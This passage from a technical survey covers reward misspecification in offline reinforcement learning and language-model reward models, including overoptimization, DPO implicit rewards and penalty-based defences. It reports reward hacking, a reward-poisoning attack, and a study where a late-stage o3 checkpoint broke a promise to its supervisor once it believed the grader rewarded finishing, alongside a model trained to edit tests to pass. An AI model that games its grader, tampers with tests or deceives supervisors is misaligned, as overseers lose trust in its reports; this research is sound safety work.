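| Cheetah, partly trained policy | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Cheetah, partly trained and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The effect was strongest for Hopper with a partly trained policy, where an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. Agents trained on false rewards did much better there than agents trained by imitation, so they weren't just copying the data.

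The training records contain many ways to stay upright, some of them slow. PSPI, a similar algorithm, kept Hopper upright for all 1,000 steps after learning from negated rewards on this dataset, but it scored only 31, compared with 101 for the true rewards. The robot would score about 31 by standing still for the whole episode, so the agent had learned to stay upright but not to do the task.

Cheetah has no length bias because every episode lasts 1,000 steps, whether the run is slow or fast. Agents trained on false rewards did about as well as the imitator when the data came from a single policy, but much worse when the data mixed partly trained and expert runs.

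Li and colleagues also propose an estimate of the bias:

best possible score / (best possible score − lowest score with any of the three false rewards)

If 100 is taken as the best possible score, ATAC's results give estimates of 11.8 for the Hopper data from a partly trained policy, 1.9 for that policy's training record, and 1.7 for the Cheetah mixture. The estimate is infinite if the lowest score reaches 100.

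### What else could explain the results

For the false rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final step, the fall itself, from the Hopper and Walker data. This matters because a recorded ending acts like a state where the agent can stay forever, so if the falls had been left in, an agent could have stayed within the data by falling. With true rewards, ATAC did about as well whether or not the data included the falls, so removing them doesn't explain its success.

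Removing the falls may explain some failures of other algorithms, however. CQL's score on Walker with a partly trained policy dropped from 81.4 with true rewards to 2.0 with zero rewards. But it also dropped to 2.1 with true rewards once the falls were removed, so the false rewards did not necessarily cause the failure. IQL also did worse after the same change. Li and colleagues suspect that value estimates become less stable when no episode has a marked end.

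Ignoring the reward also doesn't show that an agent has a survival instinct. The *decision transformer*, a network that learns to predict recorded actions and doesn't maximize rewards, has no explicit pessimism. On Hopper data from a partly trained agent, it still scored between 62 and 64 with all four versions of the reward.

The researchers used the true score to choose the strength of the pessimism separately for each dataset and each version of the rewards, which a user without the true reward couldn't do. They then trained ten new agents with each chosen setting. Even so, one PSPI setting for Hopper averaged 101.1 in two trial runs and only 58.8 in the ten that followed.

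### Tasks where success ends the episode

A robot that must open a drawer should finish quickly, so its best episodes are short. Li and colleagues studied 15 such tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each dataset had ten episodes from a hand-written program and 100 from the same program with noise added to its actions.

Successful episodes ended at the goal and were marked as finished, which acts like staying at the goal forever. Failed episodes stopped after 500 steps without that mark, so the pessimistic default applied to whatever came next. If successful episodes had not ended at the goal, they would also have run for 500 steps, and the data would generally have had no positive bias.

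With negated rewards, the long failures earned more recorded reward than the successes. ATAC still succeeded in 71% of its attempts, averaged over the 15 tasks, compared with 72% with zero rewards and 73% with the true ones. Imitation also averaged 71%. Results on individual tasks varied more. When inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded 92% of the time with negated rewards and 82% with true ones, compared with 58% for imitation. When opening a drawer, its success rate fell from 72% with true rewards to 35% with zero rewards, compared with 88% for imitation. IQL was more sensitive to the rewards, averaging 69% with the true ones and 56% with the negated ones.

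### Expert data and varied data

Two years earlier, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, had replaced all the rewards in D4RL datasets with zero or with the dataset's average reward. They wanted to find tasks on which a method for learning rewards could prove its worth. Their results, on the tasks' own scales, include these:

| Data | Algorithm | True rewards | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
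|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, expert | BEAR | 11,329 | 11,269 | 10,628 |
| Medium maze, trips to random goals | AWR | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Cheetah, untrained policy | CQL | 3,141 | −282 | −159 |

BEAR, which keeps its policy close to the recorded actions, hardly needed rewards when the data came from an expert. In the maze, the data contain trips to many places, so the agent can't identify the goal just by staying within the data. On Cheetah data from an untrained policy, CQL with a constant reward did no better than random actions.

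Other rows are harder to interpret. AWR scored 468 on the expert Cheetah data with true rewards and 493 with zeros in their place. Both scores are so far below BEAR's that we can learn little from the lack of a drop about whether rewards matter.

Shin and colleagues explained the expert results as imitation and showed why this happens with AWR. Like IQL, AWR copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that did better than expected. If every reward is zero, no action does better than expected, so all the weights are equal and the result is plain imitation. If every reward is the same nonzero constant and episodes differ in length, AWR gives more weight to actions from longer episodes when the constant is positive and from shorter ones when it is negative.

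Varied data make an agent depend on its rewards, but they also let a designer choose what it learns. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes, each 200 steps long, of a cart with a pole attached moving at random. Agents trained on the same recordings learned to balance the pole, spin it clockwise or spin it counterclockwise, depending on the reward the researchers had learned from comparisons.

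Li and colleagues conclude that collecting more diverse data can hurt when good rewards are unavailable. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that it can help in job scheduling, where good rewards are available. Those rewards add up exactly to the change in the schedule's finishing time, and every schedule takes the same number of decisions, so episode length carries no information about a schedule's quality. Random schedules included the results of more choices, which kept the learner from undervaluing good choices merely because they were unrecorded.

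### Safe data and misleading benchmarks

The theorem also gives a safety guarantee. If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably stay there too, whatever the rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues explain on the project's website, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, that the policy that collected the data need not be safe. For example, the policy behind the Hopper data often falls, but the recordings stop before it reaches an unsafe state.

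To test this, Li and colleagues deleted every step with a safety cost from 16 datasets for simulated robots and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on eight tasks and was right at the limit on a ninth. The best specialized safety method for each task, which also learned from the unsafe steps, stayed within the limit on seven. But on the four circling tasks, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit. These results come from only three runs per task, and the method needs someone to identify the unsafe steps first.

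*Survival* in this sense only keeps an agent from leaving the data. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) describes an attack that uses false rewards to make good policies within the data look bad and bad ones look good. The attack worked against several pessimistic algorithms in most of the tests on D4RL, with limited changes to the rewards. Even correct rewards may not help if the data favor the wrong behavior. Li and colleagues warn that an agent can absorb social biases from its data, and that relabeling the rewards may not remove them.

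Designers can also use the tendency on purpose. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses pessimism to keep an agent near an expert's demonstrations while the agent is still learning the expert's reward. In its example, an action missing from the data gets a value of −1/(1 − γ).

A high benchmark score may not show that an algorithm learned from the rewards. Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on false rewards and comparing the scores. *D5RL* (2024) gives other reasons to distrust D4RL: many scores are already near the maximum, and the robot data come largely from agents' training records, which don't resemble realistic data. Researchers still use D4RL tasks to test learned rewards, as in *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025). On the expert datasets in particular, scoring as well with a learned reward as with the true one is little evidence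 that the learned reward helped, unless a reward of zero scores lower.

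## What reward models give to responses nobody has compared

Pessimistic offline methods are designed to give low values to actions outside the data. Standard reward model training has no such rule. A reward model outputs a score for any response to any prompt, and the score doesn't show whether people ever compared that response with another.

Comparisons determine the scores for a prompt only up to an added constant c, because c cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula:

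σ((r(x, y₁) + c) − (r(x, y₂) + c)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

A response that appears in no comparison gets no training signal of its own. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the score of the chosen response and r⁻ that of the rejected one. Its derivative is

- −σ(r⁻ − r⁺) with respect to r⁺
- σ(r⁻ − r⁺) with respect to r⁻
- 0 with respect to the score of any other response

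If a reward model stored each response's score separately in a table, a training step would raise the preferred response's score, lower the other's by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose responses A, B and C all start at 0, people prefer A to B 88% of the time, and nobody has compared C with anything. Training ends with A at 1, B at −1 and C still at 0. These scores predict that people would prefer C to B 73% of the time. That prediction depends on C's starting value, which training never changed. If C had started at 5, it would outrank A as well.

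Comparing a response with one other doesn't always determine how it ranks against the rest. If people compared A with B and C with D, but never compared a response from one pair with a response from the other, each pair's rewards have their own undetermined constant, so the data can't determine whether A is better than D.

Adding the same constant c to the score of every response to a prompt is harmless when a language model trains on the scores, because it raises the average score for that prompt by c whatever the model does.

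### Scores from shared weights

Real reward models are neural networks, usually language models with a new output layer, so training on compared responses also changes the scores of all the others. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers h, its internal representation, and the reward model multiplies these by weights u and adds up the results. If training adjusts only u, one step on a comparison changes the score of an unseen response with representation h′ by

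η σ(r⁻ − r⁺) × h′ · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where η is the step size and the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up. The unseen response's score rises if its representation lines up better with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's.

Training on a comparison can raise an unseen response's score by more than the chosen response's. Suppose the chosen response has the representation (2, 1), the rejected one (1, 1) and an unseen one (3, 0). The difference h⁺ − h⁻ is (1, 0), so the three scores rise in the proportions 2, 1 and 3. The unseen response gets the largest increase because it has more of what distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

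A reward model's representations come from pretraining on ordinary text, before anyone compares responses. The score it gives an unrated response therefore depends on those representations as well as on the comparisons of other responses.

Such scores can be quite informative. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, begin with a theoretical model in which they are not. Each response has an independent quality, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Comparing some responses then reveals nothing about the rest, whose expected quality remains μ. A language model can beat the average only by choosing among compared responses, of which M comparisons involve at most 2M. If a share p of all responses suits a given prompt, the expected gain is at most

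σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

This limit rises slowly with the amount of data. If 1 + 2pM is 1,000, the limit is 3.7 standard deviations, and a thousand times as much data raises it to 5.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for up to 300,000 pairs of responses. With noiseless labels, the best true quality that the smaller models could select closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99, though plain log M fitted almost as well. But the researchers measured quality on 128 new prompts, so none of the responses had been compared in the training data. A reward model that gave every uncompared response the same average score would have gained nothing on these prompts, so all of the measured gains came from extrapolation, which the theoretical model leaves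 out.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Scoring every possible response of one kind makes it easier to see how reward models score responses far from their data. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for responses of one token, the unit of text a language model reads and writes. They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of the public leaderboard RewardBench. For each model, they used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and paired it with each token in the model's vocabulary as the response, about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

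Many of these tokens are word fragments, bits of computer code, emoji or blank space, which people have almost certainly never compared as answers to this question. The reward models scored them all the same, and they disagreed a good deal. Two came from the same developer:

| | Built on Gemma | Built on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "imagination" |
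| Highest score | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Among the lowest | Words for violence, slurs | Code fragments, "homosexuals" |
| Lowest score | −9.6 | −11.4 |

"Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

The average score over all shared tokens ranged from −30.4 for one reward model to 16.6 for another. Each model's scores have their own arbitrary zero, so these averages can't be compared across models, but the rankings can. The rankings were positively correlated for every pair of models, though far from identical. They were more similar between models that were close together on the leaderboard or shared a base model.

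Some low scores seem to come from extrapolating from the wrong feature. Both models in the table gave very low scores to words for minority groups, even though the question had nothing to do with those groups. Christian and colleagues think this happened because such words appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected training responses. Under Razin and colleagues' formula, a response that resembles rejected ones gets a lower score even if it doesn't share their faults.

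More frequent words also tended to score higher. Positive words are common in English and suit a question about the greatest thing, so Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. Five of the ten models still favored frequent words. When the question asked for the *worst* thing ever, eight did. A word's frequency doesn't make it a better answer to either question. The preference most likely comes from the base model, which was originally trained to predict the next word.

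Asking for the worst thing instead of the best did not simply reverse the ranking, because many tokens scored low on both questions, as one would expect of code fragments. A few scored high on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". Most of the models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones when the question was positive. The average pattern reversed with the negative question, though this was clear in only five models. People usually label data by picking the better response, so the resulting reward models may be least precise about bad responses, where safety training needs precision.

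One-token answers are unusual, and a trained language model would rarely produce most of them. But a search for high-scoring longer answers found similar patterns.

### What remains from pretraining

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the pretrained models from which the reward models were built. The study used psychologists' lists of words about *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", and *communion*, such as "friends" and "relationships". Across 27 positively worded prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, five of a Gemma-based model's ten top answers were about communion and none were about agency. For a Llama-based model, an average of 3.7 were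 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

The base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any training to follow instructions.

Christian and colleagues tested how much preference data it takes to remove such a difference by training reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during training. With 77,000 comparisons, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of the gap. That many comparisons still did not close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen, a Chinese model family.

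Other researchers had trained two reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and the two still differed greatly. The training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the base model's preferences too.

The scores a reward model inherits from its base model act like the starting values in a Q-learning table, except that nobody chose them and comparisons of other responses gradually change them. A developer who picks a base model for its performance therefore also affects how the reward model scores answers to questions that the preference data don't cover.

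### When a higher score means a worse response

A reward model's error on an unfamiliar response does little harm if nobody produces that response. But training a model to get high scores from the reward model leads it to produce responses whose scores are too high.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score followed these curves:

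- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is not the penalty weight in training. True quality rises until d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling, or d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, and then falls.

For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve can be written in terms of n. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, chosen only for illustration, it gives:

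| Responses to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

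Random errors alone would not produce the decline. Suppose the learned score equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 4 above average is then, on average, 2 above average in true quality. Average quality rises half as much as the score, but it still rises. For quality to fall as the score rises, the errors must follow a pattern that stops holding at some point.

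Gao and colleagues think this mostly happens where responses leave the reward model's training distribution. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length and keeps favoring it where extra length no longer helps. ReLU networks extend trends linearly in this way far from their training data. This explanation is an interpretation of the curves, and the experiment did not isolate the cause.

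*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) reports an extreme case. The prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The overoptimized response named no company and repeated phrases about ensuring transparency, integrity and trust until it broke off. The reward model used in training scored it 7.1, and the one that defined true quality scored it −0.9.

Many developers now use a language model to judge responses against a list of criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as satisfied. Having criteria that people wrote for the specific question might make this judge harder to fool.

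*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to separate medical questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 points to 44.

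On science questions, the score given by the stronger judge fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then, the training judge's scores on the training questions were close to the maximum.

The stronger judge also makes mistakes, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how wrong the training judge was. But if the stronger judge were only stricter by a fixed amount, its score would have kept rising too. The answers also became more alike and more formulaic late in training. Many criteria, such as being "well-organized", recur across prompts, so the same formula can satisfy them each time.

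Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion works less reliably. On the science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% when they ignored half the criteria, compared with 50.4% when they used them all. Quality still fell after its peak, but by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

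Model judges have also approved replies with almost no content.

### The reward hidden in a language model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the language model directly on people's comparisons. It still assigns scores to responses nobody has compared. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give the derivation. It starts from the usual objective, the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy π₀. For a given score r, the policy that maximizes this is

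π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in any comparison. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)))

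Here y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one. The *implicit reward* is β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). It is 0 if training has not changed the response's probability, positive if training has raised it, and negative if training has lowered it.

Probabilities must add up to 1, so training on two responses can change the implicit reward of a third. Suppose β is 1 and the reference probabilities of A, B and C are again 5%, 90% and 5%. Suppose also that the policy stores a separate number for each response and converts these numbers to probabilities with softmax. DPO training on the preference for A over B then raises A's number by 1, lowers B's by 1 and doesn't change C's. The new probabilities are 26%, 64% and 10%. C's probability almost doubles because B loses more probability than A gains. The implicit rewards are 1.66, −0.34 and 0.66, which are the table's scores of 1, −1 and 0 with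 0.66 added to each.

The loss would also allow a much larger shift. It depends on the ratio of the probabilities of A and B, not their sum, so a policy that gives A 2.6%, B 6.4% and C 91% fits the comparisons equally well.

Xu and colleagues use a similar example to prove that DPO allows more solutions than reinforcement learning on a learned reward. In their example, the reference policy gives the uncompared response a probability of 0. The KL penalty then keeps a policy trained with reinforcement learning from ever producing that response, but a policy that produces it 90% of the time can still have the lowest possible DPO loss.

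That proof depends on a response having zero probability. A language model normally gives every response some probability, in which case any policy that minimizes the DPO loss is also the best policy for some reward model that fits the comparisons equally well. In practice, reinforcement learning and DPO differ in which of these solutions training finds. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates new responses during training and the KL penalty applies to those too, while standard DPO uses only the responses in the dataset.

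Xu and colleagues ran a small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses, with one correct response for each prompt and comparisons for only some pairs. They trained small neural networks with DPO and with reinforcement learning on a separate reward model. DPO raised the probability of some responses that were missing from the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to some missing responses, but reinforcement learning with the KL penalty kept their probabilities low and found the correct answers. The experiment shows that the problem can occur in a neural network, but it is too small to show how common the problem is in language models.

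Overoptimization occurs in language models trained this way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's responses to human-written ones. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve, although the models had no separate reward model to exploit.

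### New words for the same answer

The implicit reward generalizes differently from the score of a separate reward model, even when both start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which responses are one token long and training leaves the internal representations unchanged. Both kinds of reward model learn to rank the training responses perfectly, but on tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts.

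The reason is the same as for response C. Each token has its own output weights, and the loss contains only those of the chosen and rejected tokens. The weights of unseen tokens never change, so their probabilities all rise or fall by the same factor. Their implicit rewards are therefore equal, and a tie counts as half right. A separate reward model scores an answer's representation instead of having weights for each answer, so it can rank unseen tokens correctly if good answers have similar representations.

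With longer responses, a training step that rewards an answer can lower the implicit reward of its paraphrases. Raising the probability of one token takes probability from others that would fit in the same place, and those are often the words a paraphrase would use.

To test this, Razin and colleagues asked small language models whether they agreed with various statements. The researchers wrote four responses that expressed agreement, which training favored, and four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The implicit models almost always gave the higher reward to the paraphrase that expressed disagreement.

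The same result appeared in a milder form with ordinary data. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on a general chat dataset, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them on responses that had been paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. The separate reward models usually ranked these responses more accurately than the implicit ones. On mathematics and code, which differ from chat in subject as well as wording, the implicit ones did about as well or better, so neither kind is more reliable for all unrated responses.

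Some researchers had suggested another explanation, that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with puzzles that ask for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new puzzles, but it could not produce any correct routes.

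### Acting on a belief about the grader

A capable language model can also infer a missing rating. If it has information about how a *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, would judge a response, it can act on that information before the grader scores it. Such behavior is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what the grader rewards acts the same as one that does what the developers intend.

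Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a grader's or users' preferences influence a model more by changing what the model believed those preferences were. They finetuned two copies of a model on thousands of made-up documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents never describe how a model behaves, so neither copy has any behavior to imitate. The difference between the two copies' choices shows whose preference has more influence.

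The documents need to contrast two parties' preferences because, in early tests where they described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others shared it. A model disposed to please users might then adopt the grader's style for that reason.

The researchers first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that the version trained to please users favored them over the grader, possibly because the original model already leaned toward the grader.

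They then applied it to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Over the run, the model's choices increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its choices between other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on some others.

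In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| What the documents say | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

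Højmark and colleagues generally compare such rates by their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't go much lower or higher. On that scale, the difference between the two rows is about 0.7 at the early stage and 4.2 at the late one. The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A test in which the grader rewards honesty would therefore have made the late model look better.

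Training that rewarded cheating made models' coding style depend more on their beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's coding style by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew less, from 2 points to 15.

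The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The finetuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. If the documents about the grader were more convincing than those about users, as they may have been, the results would exaggerate the grader's influence at every stage. That would not explain why the influence grew, since the researchers used the same documents throughout.

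## Discounting or rewarding unfamiliar responses in language model training

Nobody chooses the score that a reward model gives to an unfamiliar response. When developers train a language model on these scores, they can still impose a default by lowering or raising the scores of unfamiliar responses. Most developers already lower them, because the KL penalty in standard training subtracts more from responses that are improbable under the reference policy.

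### The default inside the KL penalty

For a single prompt, training with this penalty maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ the reference policy, r the learned score and β the weight of the penalty. Let π* be the policy π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z from the derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO), where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The same substitution as in that derivation, r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, turns the objective into

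β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are the same, so π* is the best policy.

Taking the logarithm of π* and multiplying by β shows how it ranks responses:

β log π*(y) = r(y) + β log π₀(y) − β log Z

The middle term discounts responses that are rare under the reference policy. With β at 0.1, a response with a reference probability of e⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 5 × 10²¹, loses 5 units. To become as likely as a response that the reference policy gives almost every time, it needs about 5 more units of reward than that response. If these are the only two responses, increasing the rare response's lead in reward from 4.5 to 5.5 units raises its share of the trained model's output from 0.7% to 99.3%.

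The exact wording of an ordinary answer is improbable too. Fifty tokens with a probability of 37% each also have a combined probability of about e⁻⁵⁰. The discount therefore matters only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

A discount of five units gives little protection, because an error of 5 on a strange response is quite possible. One of the reward models that Christian and colleagues tested scored one-word answers from −9.6 to 4.6. A larger β increases the discount, but it also reduces the effect of correct scores.

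### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trace this weakness to the logarithm in the KL penalty. If training makes a response 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the KL penalty uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 6.9, while the *chi-squared* penalty uses the ratio π/π₀ itself.

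The ratio π/π₀ also determines how far one can trust the reward model, if its training responses came from the reference policy π₀. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the model's scores on the reference policy's responses, and let C be the average of π/π₀ over the responses of the new policy π. The average error on the new policy's responses is then at most about √C × e.

For example, a reward model might be exactly right except that it overrates one response by 5, and the reference policy might give that response once in 10,000 tries. Then e is 0.05. For a policy that always gives the overrated response, C is 10,000, so the limit on the error is 100 × 0.05 = 5, which is the actual error. The KL divergence of this policy is log 10,000, or 9.2. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.92, while the overrating adds 5 to the policy's reward.

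A chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which prevents developers from calculating rewards from the probabilities as DPO does. Huang and colleagues therefore combine it with the KL penalty. To do this in DPO, they replace log z with z + log z, where z is π/π₀, and limit extreme values.

If scores span a range of R, a KL penalty allows training to multiply a response's probability by up to exp(R/β), while the combined penalty allows at most 1 + R/β. If R is 5 and β is 0.1, the limits are e⁵⁰ and 51. The rare response from the first example could become common under the KL penalty but would remain practically impossible under the combined penalty.

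Huang and colleagues show the difference with an example of four responses. Two of them are so rare that a dataset of 100 comparisons has about a 13% chance of containing neither. If it contains neither, a reward function that favors the first rare response fits the data as well as one that favors the second. The table shows the results for β = 0.1 if training arrives at the wrong function.

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference policy | KL penalty | Both penalties |
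|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40.2% | 93.4% |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Common and bad | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.255 | 0.201 | 0.467 |

With only the KL penalty, training makes the policy worse than it was at the start. Even the safe response loses probability, although it is in the data and its learned reward is correct. Huang and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for why DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one.

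If training happened to settle on the right reward function, the policy with only the KL penalty would earn 0.80 and the policy with the combined penalty would earn 0.50. If training were equally likely to settle on the right or the wrong one, the averages would be 0.50 and 0.48. In this example, the combined penalty protects against the bad case but doesn't raise the average.

Huang and colleagues prove that their method needs only single-policy coverage. With a well-chosen β, its shortfall in reward relative to any given policy is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is that policy's average ratio and n is the number of comparisons. Standard DPO has no such guarantee unless the data cover all the policies it might choose. However, the best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

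### A floor for text outside the reward data

Both penalties measure how rare a response is under the reference policy, which is a poor guide to what people have judged if the responses they compared came from other models.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure familiarity against the reward model's training data. Their reward model keeps the next-token output of the underlying language model, and they train this output to predict the text in the comparison data. They count a token as unsupported if this output gives it a probability below one in 10,000.

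Reinforcement learning then treats each token as an action. When a response contains an unsupported token, the value network learns a fixed low value for that token (−15 in the experiments). All other values follow the usual update. This resembles MOReL's halt state, with an unsupported token in place of an unknown state-action pair. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the method reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

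The researchers tested the method with a reward model of 8 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 30,000 pairs of responses that the large one had labeled, then trained a language model of 7 billion parameters on the smaller models' scores. They then paired the trained model's responses with the original model's. A small reward model agreed with the large one on 76% of the pairs with supported responses and 58% of those with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 72% for supported responses and 62% for unsupported ones in one repetition, and 75% and 59% in another.

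Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and by then training had also been selecting responses that the small reward model overrated.

With the floor, true quality kept rising for all three sizes of reward model, while it eventually fell with most of the other methods. The floor also worked at KL divergences where models trained with an ordinary KL penalty had already got worse, so distance from the reference policy is a poor guide to where a reward model is accurate.

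A floor based on single tokens is crude, though, because an unusual name can make a good answer count as unsupported, and a response made entirely of common tokens can still be unlike anything in the data.

### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

Other methods score a response lower when several reward models disagree about it. In 2023, Coste and colleagues proposed three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Eisenstein and colleagues reported the same year that such ensembles reduce but do not eliminate *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors.

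Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards, and use the *effective reward*

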